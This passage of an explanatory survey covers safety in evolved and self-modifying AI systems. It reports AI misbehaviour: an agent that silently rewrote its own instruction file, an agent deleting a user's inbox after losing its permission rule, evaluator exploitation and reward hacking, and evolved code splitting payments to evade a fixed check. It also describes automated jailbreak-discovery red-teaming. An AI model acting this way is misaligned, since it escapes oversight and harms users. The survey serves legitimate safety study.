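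This is less reassuring about refusals. Emergent misalignment was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion weights. The models that Liu and colleagues tested had 4 billion or fewer, yet they lost about a quarter of their refusals without any bad examples. A model can become more willing to help with harmful requests without developing harmful aims.

Like evolution, ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the data is harmless, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) confirms the problem but reports that methods for preventing forgetting largely preserved safety across three tasks and three models.

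A fall in refusals after evolution would therefore not show that evolution is more dangerous than the usual methods. To compare them, researchers would have to train one copy of a safe model with ES and another with GRPO until both performed equally well on a task, and then give both the same harmful requests.

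## Can evolution be used to make a system safer?

Selection can weaken safe behaviour that lowers a system's score, but developers can include safety in the score or use evolution to search for the system's faults. In 2019 Lehman urged researchers in evolutionary computation to work on such problems.

### Lehman's five problems

Lehman borrowed a list of five safety problems from Dario Amodei and colleagues and applied it to an evolved robot that cleans an office:

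- *Side effects.* The robot reaches the mess but breaks a vase on the way, because the fitness function does not mention vases.
- *Reward hacking.* The robot makes new messes to clear up, as in the earlier example.
- *Scalable oversight.* Careful inspection of the carpet after every trial costs too much, while a quick glance rewards a robot that hides dirt under the rug.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot has to try new behaviour in order to improve, and a mutated copy of a safe controller may be dangerous.
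- *Distributional shift.* The robot meets situations unlike those in which it evolved.

Researchers in evolutionary computation had rarely needed to deal with side effects, because their simulated robots usually moved through bare mazes with nothing to break. Lehman suggested adding deep holes and fragile objects to the mazes. Another suggestion was to let people choose which candidates breed. People tire of this quickly, so a model would learn to predict their choices. Lehman also proposed mutations that change behaviour only slightly, so that a safe parent would be more likely to have safe offspring.

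Researchers have since studied reward hacking in much more detail. Language models now act as inexpensive judges, which helps with oversight but adds the judges' own errors. Researchers have also studied distributional shift by searching for situations that a trained system cannot handle. Side effects and safe exploration seem to have received less attention, although they matter more now that agents can change files and run commands on real computers. Lehman also raised the still-open question of whether safety methods designed for ordinary machine learning would suit open-ended evolution, which has no fixed objective.

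### Selecting for skill and safety together

Suppose a search has produced four candidates, and developers have measured each one's success at its tasks and how often it responds safely to a set of risky requests:

| Candidate | Task skill | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% |
| B | 85% | 90% |
| C | 84% | 70% |
| D | 92% | 40% |

Selection on skill alone picks D. The simplest way to include safety is to select on a combined score, skill + *w* × safety. D wins if *w* is below 0.14, B if it is between 0.14 and 1, and A if it is above 1. The designer has to set *w* before knowing which compromises the search will find.

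*Multi-objective selection* keeps the two scores separate. It drops C, because B is better on both. None of the other three is better than another on both, so A, B and D all survive as a set of trade-offs known as a *Pareto front*. The developers can then decide how much skill to give up for safety. But until they decide, D stays in the population and can pass on its unsafe behaviour.

Another option is to set a minimum share of safe responses. If the minimum is 90 per cent, only A and B qualify, and B is chosen because it is more skilled. A minimum is easy to explain and stops a large gain in skill from making up for poor safety. It can be too strict early in a search, when there may be no candidate that meets it. A candidate may also pass by luck, so developers should retest the winner on new requests.

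More seriously, all these methods protect only the safe behavior that someone has measured. If no test involves deleting files, for example, drift can still remove the habit of asking first. A candidate can also reach the minimum safety score by refusing anything that resembles a test request, including harmless questions. A separate score for answering harmless but delicate questions would discourage this, but developers would have to think of adding it.

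### Short answers and nonsense

A flawed score would do less damage if the search method tended not to exploit it. Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) to fine-tune language models and found some evidence that ES has this tendency.

Researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to answer questions more briefly. Each question came with a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". The reward depended only on how close the model's answer was in length to the shortest correct answer, so three random characters would have received the same reward as "Red".

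A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's outputs depart from those of the original model. With no penalty or a very small one, models trained with GRPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method, sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies (ES) never did this, even though no penalty was used.

| Method | Size of penalty | Reward (higher is better) | Departure from original model | Nonsense in some runs |
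|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| ES, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| ES, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times and left the models that produced nonsense out of the averages. ES with more noise did better than every GRPO setting on both measures, though the GRPO runs varied widely in how far they moved from the original model.

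They offer two explanations. The first is that ES scores many noisy copies of a model, so it rewards a region of possible models. A model that has found a trick usually has neighbours that cannot perform it, so the average score around it is low. The second is that the two methods add randomness in different places. GRPO samples each word or symbol at random, so it may stumble on a meaningless symbol that earns a high reward and then learn to repeat it. ES adds randomness to the weights, and each copy then always gives its most likely answer.

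Qiu and colleagues say that their account of why the methods differ still needs direct evidence. The test also covered only one model, one kind of reward and one obvious trick. Even if their first explanation is right, evolution could still find a trick that survives small changes to the weights, such as answering "Yes" to everything. Evolution in general can lead to reward hacking, as it did with the simulated creatures that scored well by falling over.

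### Evolving towards preferred answers

Developers often train a model to be helpful and harmless by rewarding answers that people would prefer. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reinforcement learning in this training with an evolution strategy.

The method begins with ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning on examples, which adds small matrices to the model. It then splits each matrix into a set of directions, each with a number that sets its strength. Evolution adjusts these strengths and leaves the directions fixed. In one version, a model with 7 billion weights has about 1,800 strengths to adjust, few enough for CMA-ES.

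The safety experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's collection of human preferences between answers, with a separate model supplying the reward. ESSA earned a higher reward than a version of GRPO that also trained only small added matrices, but an independent judge, GPT-4o, did not prefer its answers overall. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to new prompts, it preferred ESSA's in 12 per cent of cases and GRPO's in 12 per cent, and judged the other 76 per cent to be ties.

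ESSA is therefore a possible substitute for GRPO here, but there is no evidence that it makes models safer than GRPO does. Its main advantage is speed: on 128 processors, it reached a target score in mathematics up to 7.8 times faster, although GRPO might have used the processors better with a larger batch. However, ESSA can need many more scored answers. In an experiment on following instructions, it used about 1.76 million, while GRPO used about 123,000. That would be a serious drawback if each safety judgment came from a person or an expensive model.

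### Making safety training harder to disturb

A model can lose some of its safety training without anyone intending it. For example, developers often compress a finished model by storing its weights less precisely, which changes all of them slightly. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a short period of gradient-free training makes safe behaviour more resistant to such changes.

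Their method has three stages:

1. Train the model on safety examples for 100 steps, using gradients.
2. Disturb one layer at a time, by adding noise or reducing its precision, and select the layers where this damages safety most.
3. Train those layers for 10 more steps without gradients. The program adds random noise to the weights, then subtracts the same noise instead, and moves the weights towards whichever version had the lower error.

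The third stage is closely related to ES but has no breeding population. It should help because it tests the model with noise added to its weights. Suppose two models both have an error of 0.10, but the noise raises the first model's error to 0.12 and the second's to 0.50. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, while training with noise favours the first. Liu and colleagues prove that one gradient-free step reduces this sensitivity on average, provided that the step is small and ordinary training has fully converged. A hundred steps may not be enough for full convergence.

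The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, according to Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe:

| Disturbance | Original model | After gradient training | After gradient-free steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Weights and internal signals in 4 bits | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
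| Noise in weights | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Noise in internal signals | 37.3% | 26.0% | 23.7% |

In most rows, gradient training had a far larger effect than the extra steps. The fall from 25.0 to 17.7 per cent is substantial, but the test appears to have used 300 requests, judging by the percentages, so a drop of one point means only three fewer successes. By another measure, noise in the weights did slightly more damage after the extra steps than before.

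In a control comparison, ten gradient-free steps protected the model more than ten extra steps of gradient training did. Training only the sensitive layers was not always better than training them all. With weights stored in 4 bits, gradient-free training reduced the success rate to 5.7 per cent when applied to every layer, but to 7.3 per cent when applied only to the selected layers. Gains were also mostly small for a second model, Qwen2 with 7 billion weights, and some measures did not improve.

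The extra training took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the gradient stage, and its peak memory use was about a third as high.

These experiments covered noise and compression. They did not test whether safety would survive further evolution or deliberate retraining to remove refusals. Resistance to noise might help during further evolution, since ES changes a model's weights mostly at random. But the gradient-free steps helped least against noise in the weights.

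### Searching for varied failures

Developers often look for a model's faults by attacking it themselves, a practice called *red-teaming*. An ordinary automated search tends to find one weakness and return many versions of it, so a repair based on the results may fix little else. Quality-diversity search looks for different weaknesses. Lehman recommended it for this purpose, citing an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which one run produced many different images that a vision network confidently misidentified.

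*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models using MAP-Elites. Its archive was a grid of 100 cells, arranged by kind of harm and style of request. A language model rewrote an archived request to fit another cell, and the new request replaced the one already there if it led the target model to give a more harmful answer.

A judge model compared the two answers directly. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred this to a numerical score because a search can reach the top of a fixed scale or end up exploiting it. They also rejected requests that were too similar to their parents. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92 to 99 per cent but made the requests much more alike.

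To repair a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, they ran the search 15 times and collected 1,500 requests. They paired the requests from 12 runs with safe refusals for training and held back the other 300 for testing:

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back requests that succeeded | 92% | 0.3% |
| Requests that succeeded in a new search | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics | 22.4% | 21.9% |
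| General knowledge exam | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The fall to 0.3 per cent overstates the repair, because the held-back requests came from the same kind of search as the training examples. A new search against the repaired model is a harder test, and it still succeeded in 39 per cent of cells. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and retraining to help. Their measure of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513.

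These results are dated because the models were small and much weaker than current ones. Later methods search more widely. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained several specialised attacker models and covered 96 to 98 per cent of their combinations of harm and style, compared with 40 to 66 per cent for Rainbow Teaming. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes an archive with labelled cells, which helps defenders group failures and decide what to repair first. Attackers can use such archives too. In tests by Samvelyan and colleagues, about half of the requests found against one model also worked on another.

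### Repairing robots

Quality-diversity search can also find ordinary situations where a system fails. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it on models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. Such models may succeed almost every time in familiar scenes but fail when the lighting changes or a bowl is in a different place.

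The search varied 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. The robot tried each simulated scene four times. A scene scored higher the more often the robot failed, but scored zero if the robot failed every time, because the next stage required a successful attempt. To keep the scenes varied, the program sorted them by the model's internal activity at the start of each attempt. Zhao and colleagues then trained the model on its own shortest successful attempt in each difficult scene, along with some of its original training data to limit forgetting.

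They compared this with random changes near the usual scene and with a search that looked only for failures. All three methods had 3,200 attempts to find scenes. These are the success rates for a model called π0.5, with difficult scenes held back from training:

| Test scenes | Before retraining | Random changes | Failures only | Quality-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
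| From random changes | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| From failure-only search | 55.0% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| From quality-diversity search | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

Quality-diversity search more than doubled success on its own held-back scenes. But averaged over all four rows, it beat the failure-only search by less than two points, and it did much worse on the failure-only search's scenes. Its lead was larger for the other two models. One improved from an average of 61.4 to 79.2 per cent. The other improved only from 52.2 to 56.1 per cent, and its success on the usual tasks fell from 96.8 to 89.6 per cent.

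Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, with 20 attempts at each of two tasks. The version retrained with quality-diversity search moved its gripper to the correct bowl more consistently than the other versions. But the search could find only failures that its 25 numbers could produce, so problems such as a slippery bowl would remain untested.

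## What limits can be set on a system that keeps changing?

A safety test examines one version of a system. If an agent changes its own instructions every night and a full test takes two weeks, the agent will have changed fourteen times by the time the results are ready. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a safety approval can become invalid over time. An assessor estimates the risk from a system's next outputs and finds it acceptable, but the risk from later outputs exceeds the acceptable limit because the system has begun producing things the assessor never considered.

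They cite a report of this happening on a small scale. An agent running on OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

The model's name is not enough to identify a version of the system, since an approval that covers "the model" can still look valid after the system's behavior has changed. In the misevolution experiments, a coding agent's refusal rate fell by almost half because it had stored new strategies in its memory, while its weights stayed the same.

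### Control and creativity

Forbidding all change would solve the problem but stop the system from evolving. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examines this tension in searches that have no fixed goal. It distinguishes between what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. If a designer had used natural evolution to create beneficial intelligence, the search would have rewarded only survival and reproduction, and the resulting humans would have pursued food, sex and much else. A taste for sugar, for example, helped their ancestors survive but now makes many people ill.

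The case for control starts from these gaps. Unlike the designer of an ordinary system, the designer of an open-ended search specifies only the conditions from which products emerge, not the products themselves. People who intervene in ecosystems face the same difficulty. Australians released cane toads to deal with a pest, but the toads failed to reduce it and did great ecological damage. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". A very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal could do far more harm, and its intelligence would not necessarily lead it to question the goal.

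Tight control, however, may prevent the discoveries that justify the search. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a society in which scientists study whatever they like and share everything, which might lead them to publish a recipe for a biological weapon. They contrast it with a society in which a central agency assigns the research and restricts what scientists tell each other, which would probably make little progress. They also argue that much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, exists because humans stopped following evolution's incentive to reproduce. A process that had held humans strictly to that incentive would have removed these things as inefficient.

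That last argument is weaker than it looks, because humans are judging their own departure. An AI system that outgrew its developers' aims might also approve of the result, but its approval would not reassure the developers. The prospects are better if there are objective moral truths on which rational agents converge, but philosophers dispute this.

Animal breeding is a more practical reason for optimism, because it shows that the products of an undirected process can respond well to later direction. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and a Russian experiment produced tame foxes in 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, but one experiment they suggest is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies end up in similar places, tests on one will be informative about the others.

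Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. This is too strong, since a faster automatic test could let developers release new versions sooner and check them more thoroughly. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on this claim, is to allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics, where a failure may be irreversible.

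### Fixed parts, evaluators and permissions

Developers can allow a search to change some parts of a system and not others. AlphaEvolve's users, for example, mark the blocks of code that may change. This stops evolution from deleting a safety check outside those blocks, but it does not guarantee that the check will remain effective. Suppose a fixed piece of code blocks any payment over £1,000. The evolved code around it could still send £5,000 by splitting it into ten payments of £500, each of which the check would allow.

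The evaluator is the most important part to protect, because an agent that can edit its own score can raise it without improving. But an agent can exploit a flaw even in an evaluator it cannot edit, as one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

Even in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, where evaluators also evolve, Iacob and colleagues fixed the scoring code and the set of judgments used to decide whether a new evaluator replaces the old one. Because the comparison uses estimated scores, a worse evaluator can win by luck. They prove that if every estimate is within η of the true score, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the old evaluator. For example, if estimates can be off by up to 2 points, an evaluator with a true score of 80 could be estimated at 78 and be replaced by one with a true score just above 76 that is estimated just above 78. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of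 judgment in the fixed set.

Permissions work best when they are enforced outside the agent's memory. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was instructed to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the program that condensed the memory dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. If the mail server had refused deletions without the user's confirmation, the lost instruction would not have mattered. Even with such a rule, the agent could still do harm through actions it is allowed to take, such as sending a private message to the wrong person.

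### Limits on distance

Another approach lets any part of the system change, but limits the size of the change. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe, or limiting how much each new output may differ from the last.

Developers can limit how much each new version differs from its predecessor, or how much it differs from the version they originally approved. Suppose they compare versions on 1,000 test questions and allow each new version to answer up to 10 of them differently from its predecessor. After 20 updates, the system could differ from the approved version on as many as 200 questions. A limit of 10 measured from the approved version would prevent this accumulation, but all 10 changed answers could still concern dangerous requests. It would also exclude most of the surprising solutions that evolution is good at finding.

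The distance between two models' weights is easier to calculate but hard to interpret. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, evolution strategies moved a model's weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, and both resulting models performed well on the trained task. A much smaller movement in a different direction could remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. Reinforcement learning often penalizes departures from the original model's outputs, which is a softer limit on change because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

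### Isolation, ancestry and release

A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment in which a program cannot reach real files, accounts or networks. A search can try dangerous variants there without doing damage, so nobody has to predict which ones are dangerous. But a variant that behaves well in the sandbox may fail outside, where conditions differ. Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying this gap by evolving agents in a crude simulation and then testing them in a more accurate one. For the walkers evolved by POET, changing some of the simulation's physical constants would be an easy first test.

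They also suggest a harder exercise for searches that cannot use a sandbox. The search would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

If a faulty version is released, a record of its ancestry helps engineers find where the fault began. In a line of 1,024 versions, they can find the first faulty one in ten tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. This works only if the fault persists once it appears and the test detects it reliably. The record must also include each version's memory, tools and settings, because rerunning the search will probably not recreate them. Restoring an earlier version does not undo actions the faulty one has already taken, such as deleting emails.

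An agent's old score may no longer be valid. When the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator, it deletes the old scores. To save computation, it then rescores an agent only when the search returns to it. Anyone restoring an ancestor agent would therefore need to test it again.

Human approval before release can catch faults that no automatic test covers, but it takes many reviewers when a system changes often. At an hour each, 200 changes a day would take 25 reviewers working eight hours. Sheth and colleagues suggest that inexpensive monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to people or more capable systems, though the monitors will miss some. Short changes are also much easier to approve. An engineer can work out what AlphaEvolve's one-line rule for Google's data centres will do, but nobody can do the same with a list of seven billion new weights.

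Published systems have used several of these limits:

| System | What stayed fixed | What judged the candidates | What the archive kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code outside the marked blocks | An evaluator supplied by the user | Programs and scores |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Rules for choosing parents and keeping children | Coding benchmarks | Agents that could still edit code |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | Tests and the method for choosing parents | Fixed tests for each task | Earlier programs |
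| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Scoring and orchestration code | Benchmarks and replaceable evaluators | A tree of agents |

None of the four projects changed the weights of its language model, so removing the evolved code would restore the original model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also used sandboxes and human supervision. Limits on how far a system can move in total from an approved version seem rare, perhaps because these projects wanted large changes. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports that its self-improving systems have still drifted into unfamiliar territory and found ways around their constraints.

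### Re-approval under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for "high-risk" systems and for general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, must complete a *conformity assessment* (a check against the Act's requirements) before putting them on the market.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

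Under the EU AI Act, a recruitment program that updates itself every month from new applications can keep learning without a new assessment if the provider documented these updates and their permitted effects on performance. If the program evolves a way to judge video interviews that the documentation doesn't cover, it needs a new assessment. Article 15 also requires reducing the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes responsible for it as the provider.

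The exception suits a search that adjusts known settings within stated bounds. It is a poor fit for open-ended evolution, because the provider would have to describe in advance what the search is meant to discover.

Providers of general-purpose models have continuing duties, such as documentation, rather than a conformity assessment before release. Providers of the most capable models must also manage risk. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on who has these duties when a model changes. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, further development by the original provider is always part of the same model's life cycle. A developer could therefore evolve its own model for years without it counting as a new model, although its existing duties would continue.

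According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, other companies that modify the model become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, their duties cover only the modification. If they cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

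### A merged model below the threshold

Model merging shows how little computation a large change can take. Suppose a company merges models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so each parent used about

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is about 1.1 × 10²³. The company then runs an evolutionary search that tests 10,000 mergers on 1,000 questions each, with answers of 500 tokens. Running a model takes only about two operations per weight per token, so the whole search uses

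2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (10,000 × 1,000 × 500) = 7 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 1/1,600 of the threshold, even if all of it counts as training. If the company did not know how much computation the parents had used, the substitute threshold would still be almost 500 times the search's total.

Yet the change in ability can be large. The merged Japanese mathematics model described earlier did far better than any of its parents. A merged model can inherit a parent's unsafe behaviour too. Evolving an agent's scaffold is an even clearer case, because it changes no weights and may use no training computation.

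The merged model would not necessarily escape the rules. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and treats computation as only an indication. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, adds that authorities should assess each case separately. The Commission's FAQ mentions only the computation threshold, so a company that read nothing else would probably conclude that it had no new duties as a provider. If the company built the merged model into a recruitment system, the rules for high-risk systems would still apply.

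The Commission has reason to prefer a high threshold, because most fine-tuning makes modest changes and treating every adapted model as new would burden thousands of small developers. Computation is also easier to measure than a change in ability, though it was a better indicator of such changes when new abilities came mainly from more training.

### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical AI get approval for future changes along with the original product by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes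 without a new application for each one. Commenting on an earlier version of the guidance, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) noted that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

For example, a plan for a program that detects eye disease might allow retraining on photographs from two new cameras. It might let a new version go ahead only if it detects at least 90 per cent of cases in a set of 2,000 held-back images. A version that also diagnoses skin disease would need a new application, because the plan did not include it.

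An evolutionary search could work within such a plan, but if it tested hundreds of versions on the same 2,000 images, the manufacturer would need to set aside other images to test the winning version.

This arrangement is much stricter than the rules for general-purpose models. It is practical because a medical device has a defined use and its manufacturer can state what counts as success. A system meant to handle unspecified tasks has neither advantage.

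### Company thresholds for faster AI research

Testing each version separately can also fail to show that new versions are appearing faster. Some AI companies have therefore set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. These thresholds apply whether the speed-up comes from evolution or from agents that write code and run experiments.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a model meets the policy's threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress across its models, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

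Doubling progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output, according to a rough calculation in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's abilities depend on both computation and methods, so if computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments does not speed up, doubling the pace of improvement in methods takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner. The model is very simple, but Anthropic staff informally estimate a gain of about twelve times.

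METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, a staff survey was small and the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

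METR published that review on 5 November, alongside a broader study. For the study, its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

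Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

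On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned a trend rather than a single model. Using expectations also avoids waiting for benchmark results that arrive only after the faster research has taken place. But Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

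Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Its plans include recording critical development activity, using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and systematically testing its models' alignment. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold with a stronger consequence. If AI made a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

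Yang (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site DoNews, reports on an earlier version of the filing, in which Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.
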